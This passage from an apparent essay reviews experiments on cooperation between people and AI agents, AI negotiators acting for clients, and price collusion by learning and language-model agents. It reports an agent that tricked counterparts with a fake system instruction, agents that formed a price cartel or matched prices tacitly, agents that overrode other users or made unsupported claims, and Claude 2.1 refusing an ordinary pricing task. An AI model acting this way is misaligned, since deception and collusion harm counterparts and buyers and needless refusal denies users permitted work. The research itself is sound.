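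Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve on which people's cooperation first rises and then falls as agents break more promises. The curve mostly compares three personas that also differ in other ways, so it doesn't show that an agent should break a few promises. The experiment had no agent that kept every promise but declined to make one to a partner who seemed unreliable, and such an agent might have earned the same respect.

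### Earning cooperation and earning money

The agent that got the most cooperation didn't earn the most for itself. Once two partners had agreed to cooperate, the rates at which each side broke its word imply these average earnings, assuming that the two choices were independent:

| Partner | Partner's points | Participant's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 51 | 51 | 103 |
| Fair agent | 38 | 71 | 109 |
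| Generous agent | 29 | 77 | 106 |
| Selfish agent | 41 | 46 | 87 |

The fair agent produced the highest total, but nearly two thirds of it went to the participant. The selfish agent earned slightly more than the fair one even though people cooperated with it far less.

A principal could do better still by sending a selfish agent into a population of fair ones. Participants kept 43% of their agreements with fair agents, so an agent that always defected but that they mistook for a fair one would average 57 points. If many principals did this, people would stop cooperating and all the agents would earn less. Principals whose agents make one-off deals therefore face a social dilemma. Fairness can benefit a single principal only if people can tell its agent apart from the others or will deal with it again.

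### One conversation before a repeated game

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall and colleagues (2018) had people and machines play repeated games. The machine could send pre-programmed messages, which economists call cheap talk because they are free to send and not binding. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation and brought it to the level of human pairs. They take this as a sign that the lack of a way to communicate may have limited machines more than their learning algorithms did.

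Their own experiment tested this with free conversation. At two British universities, 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 180 of them against the reasoning model GPT-5.2 and 54 against each other. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. Each person played seven games, and the AI had no memory of earlier games. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing.

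The researchers also estimated which mix of six simple strategies best fitted people's choices. The table shows the four most important, including grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

| Partner and chat | People cooperated | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% |
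| AI, chat before the game | 84% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with another person. That difference was borderline significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. There was no sign that people cooperated less with the AI than with a person.

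The sessions with AI chat took place in Lancaster and the other two groups played in Birmingham, so measuring the effect of chat or comparing AI with human partners also means comparing students at different universities. The researchers don't expect the two universities' students to behave differently, because they recruited them in the same way. Participants had 120 seconds to talk with the AI before each round but 40 seconds with each other, because the AI took time to respond.

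The change in strategies is less certain than the change in cooperation. People appeared to play tit-for-tat with each other but to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. However, always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger can't be distinguished until somebody defects, because they produce the same moves up to that point. With AI chat before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection. The drop in tit-for-tat is statistically clear, but the rise in unconditional cooperation is not quite significant.

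### Why one conversation was enough

Anwar and Georgalos attribute the result to the AI's predictability. In every condition, it cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in at least 81% of cases, and in nearly all cases when there was no chat. The study's design followed an earlier experiment with human pairs, in which talking before every round raised cooperation by 11 points more than talking once. The researchers suggest that people use the extra talks to repair a relationship after a defection, and that this was rarely necessary with the AI.

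The payoffs help explain why people needed to talk. Over an average game, two cooperators earn 150 points each. Someone who always defects earns 105 against a partner who answers defection with defection, 185 against a partner who always cooperates, and 85 against another constant defector. If the AI either plays grim trigger or always defects, a selfish person should expect to earn more by playing grim trigger as long as the probability that the AI plays it is above 27%. The 40% who seemed to defect throughout without chat must have been very pessimistic about the AI, or have hoped that it would keep cooperating when they defected. The AI can correct both beliefs in conversation by saying that it will cooperate and that it will respond to defection.

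The AI kept its promises to cooperate much more reliably than it carried out its threats to punish. Anwar and Georgalos report that speakers honored 94 to 98% of their promises to cooperate if the other did, but carried out only half of their threats. They attribute this behavior to the participants, but the figures combine both sides of the conversation, and nearly all of the statements came from the AI. When players could chat before every round, about 560 of their chat turns contained threats, and only about 14 of those turns were a human's. People still cooperated 85% of the time.

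### What the experiment can't show about a selfish AI

GPT-5.2 behaved well in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an AI that talked in the same way and then exploited them. Wang and colleagues' selfish agent did this in one-shot games. It broke most of the agreements it made, which it reached in about 80% of its meetings, and people cooperated with it least. But those participants had ten rounds to learn what such agents were like, and someone who meets only one such agent may not find out in time.

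GPT-5.2's good behavior is also only weak evidence that it cares about people, since a payoff maximizer would cooperate too if it expected its partner to reciprocate. GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently in the diner's dilemma and in games with a known last round.

If many people cooperate unconditionally with an AI, a payoff maximizer that discovered this would defect and earn 185 points, while the person earned nothing. A person who played tit-for-tat would limit that loss to about one round. The high cooperation that Anwar and Georgalos found is therefore good for people facing an AI that reciprocates, but it could let a selfish AI exploit them.

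### What people expect of a language model

Neither experiment measured what people expected of the AI before they played. Barak and Costa-Gomes came closer to measuring this in their beauty contest, where 72 students guessed against two other people and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average. Most of the shift came from the roughly one in six students who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks.

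Students who chose zero, the equilibrium, often explained that the models could reason well. Some also said the models would cooperate, which surprised the researchers. These students may have been thinking that players who choose the same number share the prize, so everyone could settle on zero.

Both models, the older GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, in fact chose 50. The newer models in the previous beauty contests guessed much lower. The students' mistake did not hurt them, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. The students also always faced the models after playing against people, so some of the drop may come from having had longer to think about the game.

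In the beauty contest, people may choose zero whether they expect the machine to reason like a game theorist or to cooperate. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a machine that reasons like a game theorist will defect and a cooperative one will not. People who expect the machine to defect will defect to protect themselves, while people who expect it to cooperate may reciprocate or defect to take advantage of it. A person's defection therefore doesn't reveal what they expected of the machine. Anwar and Georgalos propose asking people about their expectations as the next step.

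### Why the experiments disagree

In one experiment, people exploited Wang and colleagues' generous agent, while in another they cooperated with GPT-5.2, which almost always opened with cooperation. The consequences of defecting explain much of this conflict. The generous agent kept every agreement, and participants who defected never met it again. GPT-5.2 usually answered defection with defection, and participants often faced it again in the next round. Defecting was more profitable than cooperating in the first experiment but usually less profitable in the second.

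People cooperated most when they could both agree on a rule and expect to play again. In repeated games without communication, they cooperated with GPT-5.2 only half the time. In the one-shot games, they agreed to cooperate with every type of agent and then broke more than half of those agreements, although a study by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) found that communication can still help in one-shot games.

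When a machine can't converse, rewards and punishments may have some of the same effect. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a repeated public goods game with nearly 2,000 people. Allowing players either to reward or to punish each other increased cooperation with partners they assumed to be machines, but only allowing both eliminated the machine penalty.

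Telling people that their partner was a machine mattered less for the fair agent than for the others. In Wang and colleagues' data, the fair agent's gap to a human partner was nearly the same whether or not people knew. When they knew, the gap was almost 11 points larger for the generous agent and 14 points larger for the selfish one. The participants came from different cities, so these comparisons are rough.

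Finally, the experiments differ in who receives the machine's earnings. Wang and colleagues and Anwar and Georgalos paid their participants but don't mention anyone receiving the machine's points, so a person who exploited the machine took nothing from anyone. People might feel guiltier about exploiting an agent that works for a customer, because the customer could lose money.

Research by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) suggests that the penalty persists even when a language model makes decisions on behalf of another person. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that participants trusted less when they knew an AI was deciding, but behaved normally when they weren't sure. Anwar and Georgalos also cite an experiment by von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025) in which people's social preferences toward machines differed from those toward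 people even when the payoff structures were identical. The machine penalty therefore can't come only from machines having no use for money.

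## Agents that bargain on someone's behalf

In the experiments on how people treat machines, apparently nobody lost money when a participant exploited the machine. But when an agent bargains for a client, the client loses whatever the agent gives away.

Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 for a used bicycle and the seller will accept $60 or more, so they have $40 to divide. If the buyer's agent has the Fehr-Schmidt utility and a strong enough dislike of getting more than the seller (β above 0.5), it prefers an equal split at $80. It prefers this even if it knows the seller would take $61, so the client pays $19 more because of the agent's fairness.

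An agent that optimizes only for price offers $61. If the seller takes offence and leaves, the client loses the $20 it would have gained from an equal split, and may also lose a seller it will need again. If the agent lied to get its price, a court may undo the deal.

A tougher agent earns more when its better terms outweigh the deals it loses. An agent that takes half of the $40 and closes 90% of its deals earns an average of $18 per negotiation. One that takes $26 has to close just over 69% of its deals to earn as much.

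Giving the other side what it wants can also help the client. Suppose a tenant values an early move-in date at 8 points and a short lease at 2, while the landlord values a late date at 2 and a long lease at 8. Each gets 5 points if they meet halfway on both issues, but 8 if the tenant chooses the date and the landlord chooses the lease length. Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade log-rolling. Fairness reduces the client's payoff most when the two sides are dividing a fixed sum, as in haggling over a price.

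Some agents have given away their clients' money for reasons that have little to do with fairness. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude ran a small shop, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose client hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent bought one for $900, a discount from the typical price of $1,000. Ordinary software could have prevented both mistakes by blocking sales below cost and purchases over budget.

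### Project Deal

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without checking back with anyone.

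Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged actual goods for only one of the all-Opus markets, in which agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

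People did better with Opus on most objective measures:

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | Narrowly not |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | No |

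Each price advantage was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, a seller sold a broken bicycle for $38 when represented by Haiku, and sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus. The price estimates may overstate how much better Opus haggles, because Opus agents may also have found better opportunities.

People didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker model. Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets without telling them what differed. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. But with so few people, the test could have missed a real preference.

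Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). These averages don't establish that individual deals were fair, because deals unfair in opposite directions could also average near 4. Outside an experiment, clients would find a loss even harder to spot, since they would see only the price their own agent got.

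Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, but this made no detectable difference. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, almost entirely because those sellers had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Another participant wanted to come across as nice because the other traders were coworkers, so an agent that got as much money as possible from them would have served that participant badly.

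This evidence comes from a small group of volunteers who were coworkers and traded mostly cheap items, in a market that Anthropic hadn't designed to be especially competitive. Hard bargaining might matter more between companies.

### Project Swap

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others. They also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check how well the agents represented them.

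After a five-minute chat with its client, an agent put 61% of the possible pairs among ten books in the same order as the client did, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent with that error rate will sometimes bargain hard for the wrong book. The researchers found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their clients, and less because of how they traded.

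They then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Colliander (2026) gives some of the figures in a Swedish news report, *AI ska förhandla din lön*. There were 201 participants. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everybody got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its score by about 0.12, six times as much.

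One likely reason is that telling an agent to be ruthless changes only what it tries to get, while a stronger model can be better at finding partners, judging offers and closing deals. In Project Deal, Opus users closed more deals and got better prices. In both experiments, clients gained more from a more competent agent than from a more selfish one.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* that some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their clients had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. The researchers had told these agents to look after the others. An agent that did the same in a commercial market without its client's permission would be spending the client's money to benefit strangers.

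Other studies disagree about how much the model matters. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models and found that better models did not negotiate better. The models opened at one extreme of the range of possible deals and kept to fixed targets whatever their bargaining power, while people adapted. But Stanford HAI reports that sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents, which agrees with Anthropic's results. In *PieArena* (2026), which used business school exercises, the best agents negotiated at the level of MBA students, so some earlier limits may no longer apply.

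In December 2026, Yale University announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models that examines which one does best and why. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) notes that the announcement did not name the models or the winner.

### Warmth, toughness and tricks

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of instructions, while Project Deal and Project Swap compared only a few. In its tournament, 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. Each agent met every other agent in three negotiations. One was the sale of a chair, where the two sides divided a fixed sum. The others were a rental contract and a job offer, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on issues they valued differently. The 2025 version covers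 about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000.

GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness, empathy and a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side's needs. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often and left their counterparts more satisfied. When they reached a deal, they claimed less of the value, while more dominant agents claimed more. In the rental and job negotiations, the extra deals outweighed the worse terms, so warmer agents earned more overall.

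MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes four of the agents:

| Agent | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Art of the Deal | Use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness | Counterparts often walked away, and it struggled to claim value |
| Therapist 2.0 | Build rapport, then use what it learns to get the most from the deal | Closed deals, claimed value and left counterparts satisfied |
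| NegoMate | Work out its aims, priorities and walk-away point before negotiating | Won the tournament overall |
| Inject+Voss | Trick the other agent into revealing its best offer | Did very well, especially at claiming value |

Therapist 2.0 had a warm manner, but it was a payoff maximizer whose prompt told it to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. Its success supports giving agents a human-like manner, but it isn't evidence that they should share the human concern for fair terms.

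According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), human negotiators rarely manage to be both very warm and very dominant, even when instructed to. AI agents can do it reliably. They can also stay warm toward a hostile counterpart and begin the next negotiation unaffected. A person negotiating with an agent may therefore mistake its warmth for a sign of good terms.

The tournament is also limited as evidence about loyalty to a client in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, so the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other respects. The scoring counted the counterpart's impression and the speed of agreement along with the value claimed, so the overall winner wasn't necessarily the agent that earned its client the most. Ratings by people and by agents correlated at 0.54, so warmth probably pleases people too,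 but that doesn't show that it gets a client better terms from them.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. Someone who badly needs the deal may stay even if the other side is cold.

Aggressive bargaining did work in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), in which 216 people, several language models and specially built statistical agents played the same games. The statistical agents gained the most, even though others frequently rejected their aggressive proposals. These games had several players and changed over time, so a rejection may have done little harm because the agent could make another proposal. In the tournament, by contrast, an agent got nothing from a negotiation if its counterpart walked out.

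### What an agent owes the other side

Inject+Voss got its results by deception. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, with a promise that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. A client who cared only about money might be glad to have such an agent, but someone has to decide whether it may deceive its counterparts.

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how to approach this kind of problem. Loupia (2026) writes in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that the company wanted to understand how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. According to the Chinese account, a person familiar with the work said Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. The company was also weighing how often an agent should consult its client and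 how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. Colliander adds that the company had explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules, like a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment.

A lawyer works for the client's goals but may use only certain means. The American Bar Association's model rules, on which most US states base their own, forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. But a lawyer generally doesn't have to volunteer facts that would help the other side. The client decides whether to accept a settlement.

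Anthropic already takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, helps with defense because it gives instructions inside quoted text or tool outputs no authority by default. An agent that applied this rule correctly would treat the fake system instruction from Inject+Voss as another message from its counterpart.

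In the bicycle sale, an agent that worked like a lawyer could offer $61 without revealing its client's $100 limit, but it could not invent a second seller asking $55. It would offer more if it expected this seller to refuse $61, but only because a failed deal would hurt its client. It would let the client decide whether to split the money equally.

A fair-minded agent includes the counterpart's interests in its own aims, so it may give money away even when its client gains nothing. A pure payoff maximizer avoids this, but it will deceive the other side whenever it expects to gain by it. Letting the client set the agent's goals while limiting what the agent may do avoids both problems. Such an agent can still use an accurate model of people, be polite, and commit to refusing low offers if the client wants that.

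Lawyers have more room to bluff than Claude does. Under the model rules, statements about what price a client would accept don't usually count as material fact, so a lawyer whose client would take $60 can say that $80 is the minimum. Under its constitution, Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, so it could decline to reveal the minimum but not misstate it. This rules out some bluffs, but an agent with a reputation for never lying can make a true limit credible, which Schelling's house buyer needed a $5,000 bet to do. However, counterparts may learn to draw conclusions from such an agent's silence.

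Honesty rules are hard to sustain if only some agents follow them. Inject+Voss did well at claiming value, so clients who choose between honest and dishonest agents face a social dilemma. The legal profession deals with this by licensing lawyers and punishing those who break the rules. According to Colliander, Anthropic makes a similar comparison with finance in its report on Project Swap, since US stockbrokers must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need comparable certification, as well as a test of whether an agent has understood its client. An agent that gets 61% of pairs right might fail such a test if it were demanding.

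Three problems remain even if all agents are honest. The first is unequal skill. The Haiku users in Project Deal got worse prices without anyone having to deceive them. Colliander reports Vaccaro's point that capable models could give skilled representation to people who could never afford it. But the gap could widen, Vaccaro adds, if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

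The second is that one company's model may represent both sides. A lawyer can't normally do this without the clients' informed consent, but Claude did it in every sale in Project Deal. Where this is common, a developer's instructions about how considerate its model should be could affect prices across a market. If rival sellers' agents are considerate toward each other, that could even amount to price-fixing.

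Loyal agents may also serve a group badly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. In the food orders, agents did better when they were prevented from ordering until they had read their messages.

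A signed mandate could settle part of the loyalty question, because clients could state how much they are willing to give up for the other side's sake. The participant in Project Deal who wanted to be nice to coworkers could put that in writing, and the agent would then be acting loyally by being generous. But a mandate binds only the client and the agent, so the counterpart's protection against deception has to come from the developer's rules or the law.

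## When cooperation between agents harms outsiders

Reciprocity between competing sellers is collusion. Each keeps its price high as long as the other does, so their buyers pay more. This is the most serious objection to making reciprocity a general rule for AI agents, because the habit that makes an agent a good partner can also help it sustain a cartel.

### Two sellers who match prices

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, ran an experiment with people and pricing programs in a simple market. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. In each round, each of 60 buyers wants one unit and will pay up to $4. They buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Prices are in whole dollars.

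If the sellers meet only once, a price of $1 each is an equilibrium. Each seller earns $30 and would lose every buyer by charging more. ($2 is also an equilibrium, because cutting from $2 to $1 doubles a seller's customers but halves what each one pays. Werner uses the lower price as the competitive benchmark.)

Now suppose the sellers meet repeatedly, with a 95% chance of another round after each one. Both play tit-for-tat, starting at $4 and then copying the other's last price.

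| Per round | One-shot equilibrium ($1) | Price matching ($4) |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller's profit | $30 | $120 |
| Total paid by the buyers | $60 | $240 |
| Buyers' gain (value minus price) | $180 | $0 |

A seller who cuts to $3 attracts every buyer and earns $180, a gain of $60. But the other seller then charges $3 too. To bring the price back up, the first seller has to charge $4 while the rival is still at $3, so it sells nothing for a round and forgoes the $120 it would have earned had both stayed at $4. Longer or deeper cuts don't pay either, so the best response to a price matcher at $4 is to stay at $4.

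If $4 and $3 were the only possible prices, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Two sellers at $4 earn $120 each, and two at $3 earn $90 each. If only one charges $3, that seller earns $180 and the other earns nothing. An agent that cooperates reliably in laboratory dilemmas would keep the price at $4 here, and the payoff table leaves out the buyers who pay it.

### Payoff maximizers collude too

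The folk theorem implies that collusion can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, so a payoff maximizer that looks far enough ahead may collude as readily as a reciprocator. Suppose a payoff maximizer competes with a seller that starts at $1 and then matches its rival's previous price. If the maximizer raises its price to $4, it loses $30 in the first round, but the other seller then raises its price too, and the maximizer earns an extra $90 in every later round.

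Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple programs can learn to collude without communicating or being told to. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much each price will earn in the long run, given the prices in the last round. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates its estimates from the profit it makes.

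Two such programs ended up with profits 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices pays. To check this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. In about half of the sessions, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's, and in the rest it was close to one.

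The programs competed when retaliation couldn't work. When the researchers greatly reduced the weight on future profits, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from rounding prices. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices. These programs were designed only to maximize profit, so the threat of losing future profit was enough to make them collude.

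A collusive agent can also be very safe for its principal. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a program, trained in a similar way, that charges the monopoly price when it competes with a copy of itself and that nobody can profitably exploit.

In the example, only an agent that plays the one-shot equilibrium in every round reliably protects the buyers. It charges $1 whatever its rival does, so a price-matching rival also drops to $1. But the agent earns $30 a round when it could earn $120, so a seller has little reason to choose it.

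### Pricing agents that run on language models

Language models don't need the slow training that Q-learning requires. With middling settings, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, far too many for a firm to train them in a real market.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of language-model agents in essentially the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both agents' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and could leave notes for its next decision. It was told that it had a competitor, but not that the competitor was an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

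Every prompt asked for the highest long-run profit, and none mentioned collusion or retaliation. One version, the profit prompt, added that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermines profitability. Another, the sales prompt, suggested trying risky or aggressive options and noted that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. These are the average prices in the last 50 rounds, for a product that costs 1 to make:

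| Agents | Average price |
|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 1.47 |
| GPT-4 with the sales prompt | 1.69 |
| GPT-4 with the sales prompt, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.2 with the profit prompt | 1.79 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 |

GPT-4 agents with the profit prompt charged significantly more than those with the sales prompt, and their profits came close to the monopoly level. With either prompt, the agents always answered that a lower price would sell more, so the difference didn't come from what they knew. In the GPT-5.2 result from February 2026, buyers paid 22% more than they would have at the one-shot equilibrium, so two years of progress in models had not removed the problem.

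Telling agents to prefer earlier profit did not change prices, though it should have weakened collusion by making future retaliation matter less. The agents also mentioned price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future made the model reason about it more.

To test whether these notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price rose by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Worry about price wars therefore raises prices, but by less than a fifth of the gap between the sales-prompt agents' price and the one-shot equilibrium.

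The agents also retaliated far less than a price matcher would. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit prompt cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and an agent with the sales prompt cut by even less. When an agent with the profit prompt faced one with the sales prompt, the second charged less and earned more. So it is less clear than with Q-learning that a credible threat of punishment keeps prices high, though buyers pay the higher price either way. Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly, to cover any above-competitive price that learning algorithms reach without human design.

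Agents that talk to each other can collude explicitly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs competed on price, each seeking its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Pre-game conversation helped people and GPT-5.2 cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but in this market, communication led the agents to form a cartel.

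When the researchers removed the private channel, the agents matched each other's public prices to the penny, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because competing sellers of the same product would also charge the same price, and Anthropic doesn't say how high these prices were.

Agents can also collude without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that could sell several products divided the market between them.

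### People collude as well

Werner's experiment shows that human-like play doesn't protect buyers, because people collude too. He trained Q-learning programs against each other and selected the best performer to compete with people. Participants knew which sellers were programs, and each program's profits went to another participant, so taking its customers cost that participant money.

| Sellers | Average price with two sellers | Average price with three sellers |
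|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One program, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two programs and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Programs only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. Even without communicating, pairs of people charged 2.14 on average in their first game and 2.84 in their third. Groups of three people started lower but reached 2.40, about the same as three programs. With two sellers, replacing one person with a program didn't significantly change the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level.

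The selected program played a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the last round, and 1 after almost any other outcome. A person could exploit this by charging 3 whenever the program charged 4, and then 1 when it retaliated by charging 1. Against two programs, this earned 180 and 20 in alternate rounds, an average of 100, compared with 80 for cooperating. Against one program, it averaged 105, less than the 120 from cooperating. Werner estimates that 29% of people exploited the program this way in both cases.

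Prices were lowest when two people faced one program. The program returned to a price of 4 only if both people charged the same price as it did in the same round. Most groups failed to coordinate on high prices, so buyers benefited.

Tit-for-tat had the opposite effect in the same position. *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) found that prices were significantly higher when one of three sellers used a version of it than when all three were people. The firm that used it earned less than its rivals. *Hybrid collusion*, an earlier version of the study, reports no significant effect with four sellers.

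### Whose payoff should a fair agent count?

The Fehr-Schmidt utility doesn't penalize the $4 price in the first example, because both sellers earn $120 and the formula doesn't include the buyers. Giving more weight to the other seller's profit makes the problem worse. When the price goes from $1 to $4, a selfish agent gains $90 a round, but an agent that values its rival's profit at half its own counts a gain of $135.

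An agent that also counts half of the $180 that buyers lose from the higher price still comes out $45 ahead. An agent that valued everyone's money as much as its own would be indifferent between the two prices, because the sellers gain everything the buyers lose. It would object to the higher price only if the increase made some people stop buying, as happens in Fish and colleagues' market, where sales fall from about 94 units at the one-shot equilibrium to 73 at the monopoly price.

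Whether cooperation between agents is desirable depends on how it affects those left out of it. A fairness norm has to count the interests of third parties, and in a market it may have to give buyers' interests more weight than those of rival sellers. A rule against coordinating prices with competitors protects buyers without requiring agents to weigh payoffs.

Defenders of human-like agents can reply that people already have a rule against cooperating in ways that harm outsiders. Two bakers may share an oven or lend each other flour, but they aren't allowed to fix the price of bread. On this view, an agent that had really learned human norms would be a good partner but would refuse to join a cartel.

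The reply works better against explicit agreements than against silent price matching. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements. Werner's participants made no agreement and still kept prices well above the competitive level, so an agent that copied them would do the same.

Current tests also don't show that models reliably follow the rule against open agreements. Anthropic's agents broke it within three rounds. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not and called such price-setting illegal and unethical. The GPT-4 pricing agents made no agreement, so they didn't strictly contradict this answer, but a shopkeeper who relied on it would not have expected the prices they set.

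Claude 2.1, an older model, made the opposite mistake. In a trial with a single seller, where there was nobody to collude with, it refused to continue in two of three runs. In one refusal, it said its advice could manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers.

Fish and colleagues didn't mention competition law in their prompts, so their results don't show how the agents would have priced if told to obey it. A firm would have to test that instruction, since the instruction about earlier profit didn't have the expected effect. The firm also couldn't simply blame the model. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in May 2026.

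None of these experiments directly tests whether a model can tell a cartel from a partnership. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same payoffs in two scenarios. In one, it is a business partner whose cooperation harms nobody else. In the other, it is a seller whose cooperation raises the price for buyers. A model that had learned the distinction would cooperate in the first scenario and compete in the second.

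## Groups and markets that mix people and AI agents

Most teams and markets will mix people, agents that return cooperation, and possibly agents that play the one-shot equilibrium, as several reasoning models did in 2025. How much the equilibrium players affect everyone else depends on how the others respond to them.

### When a few players move the rest

Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, ask when a minority of one type determines the outcome for a whole group. Building on work by the economists John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman, they conclude that it depends on whether the players' choices offset or reinforce each other.

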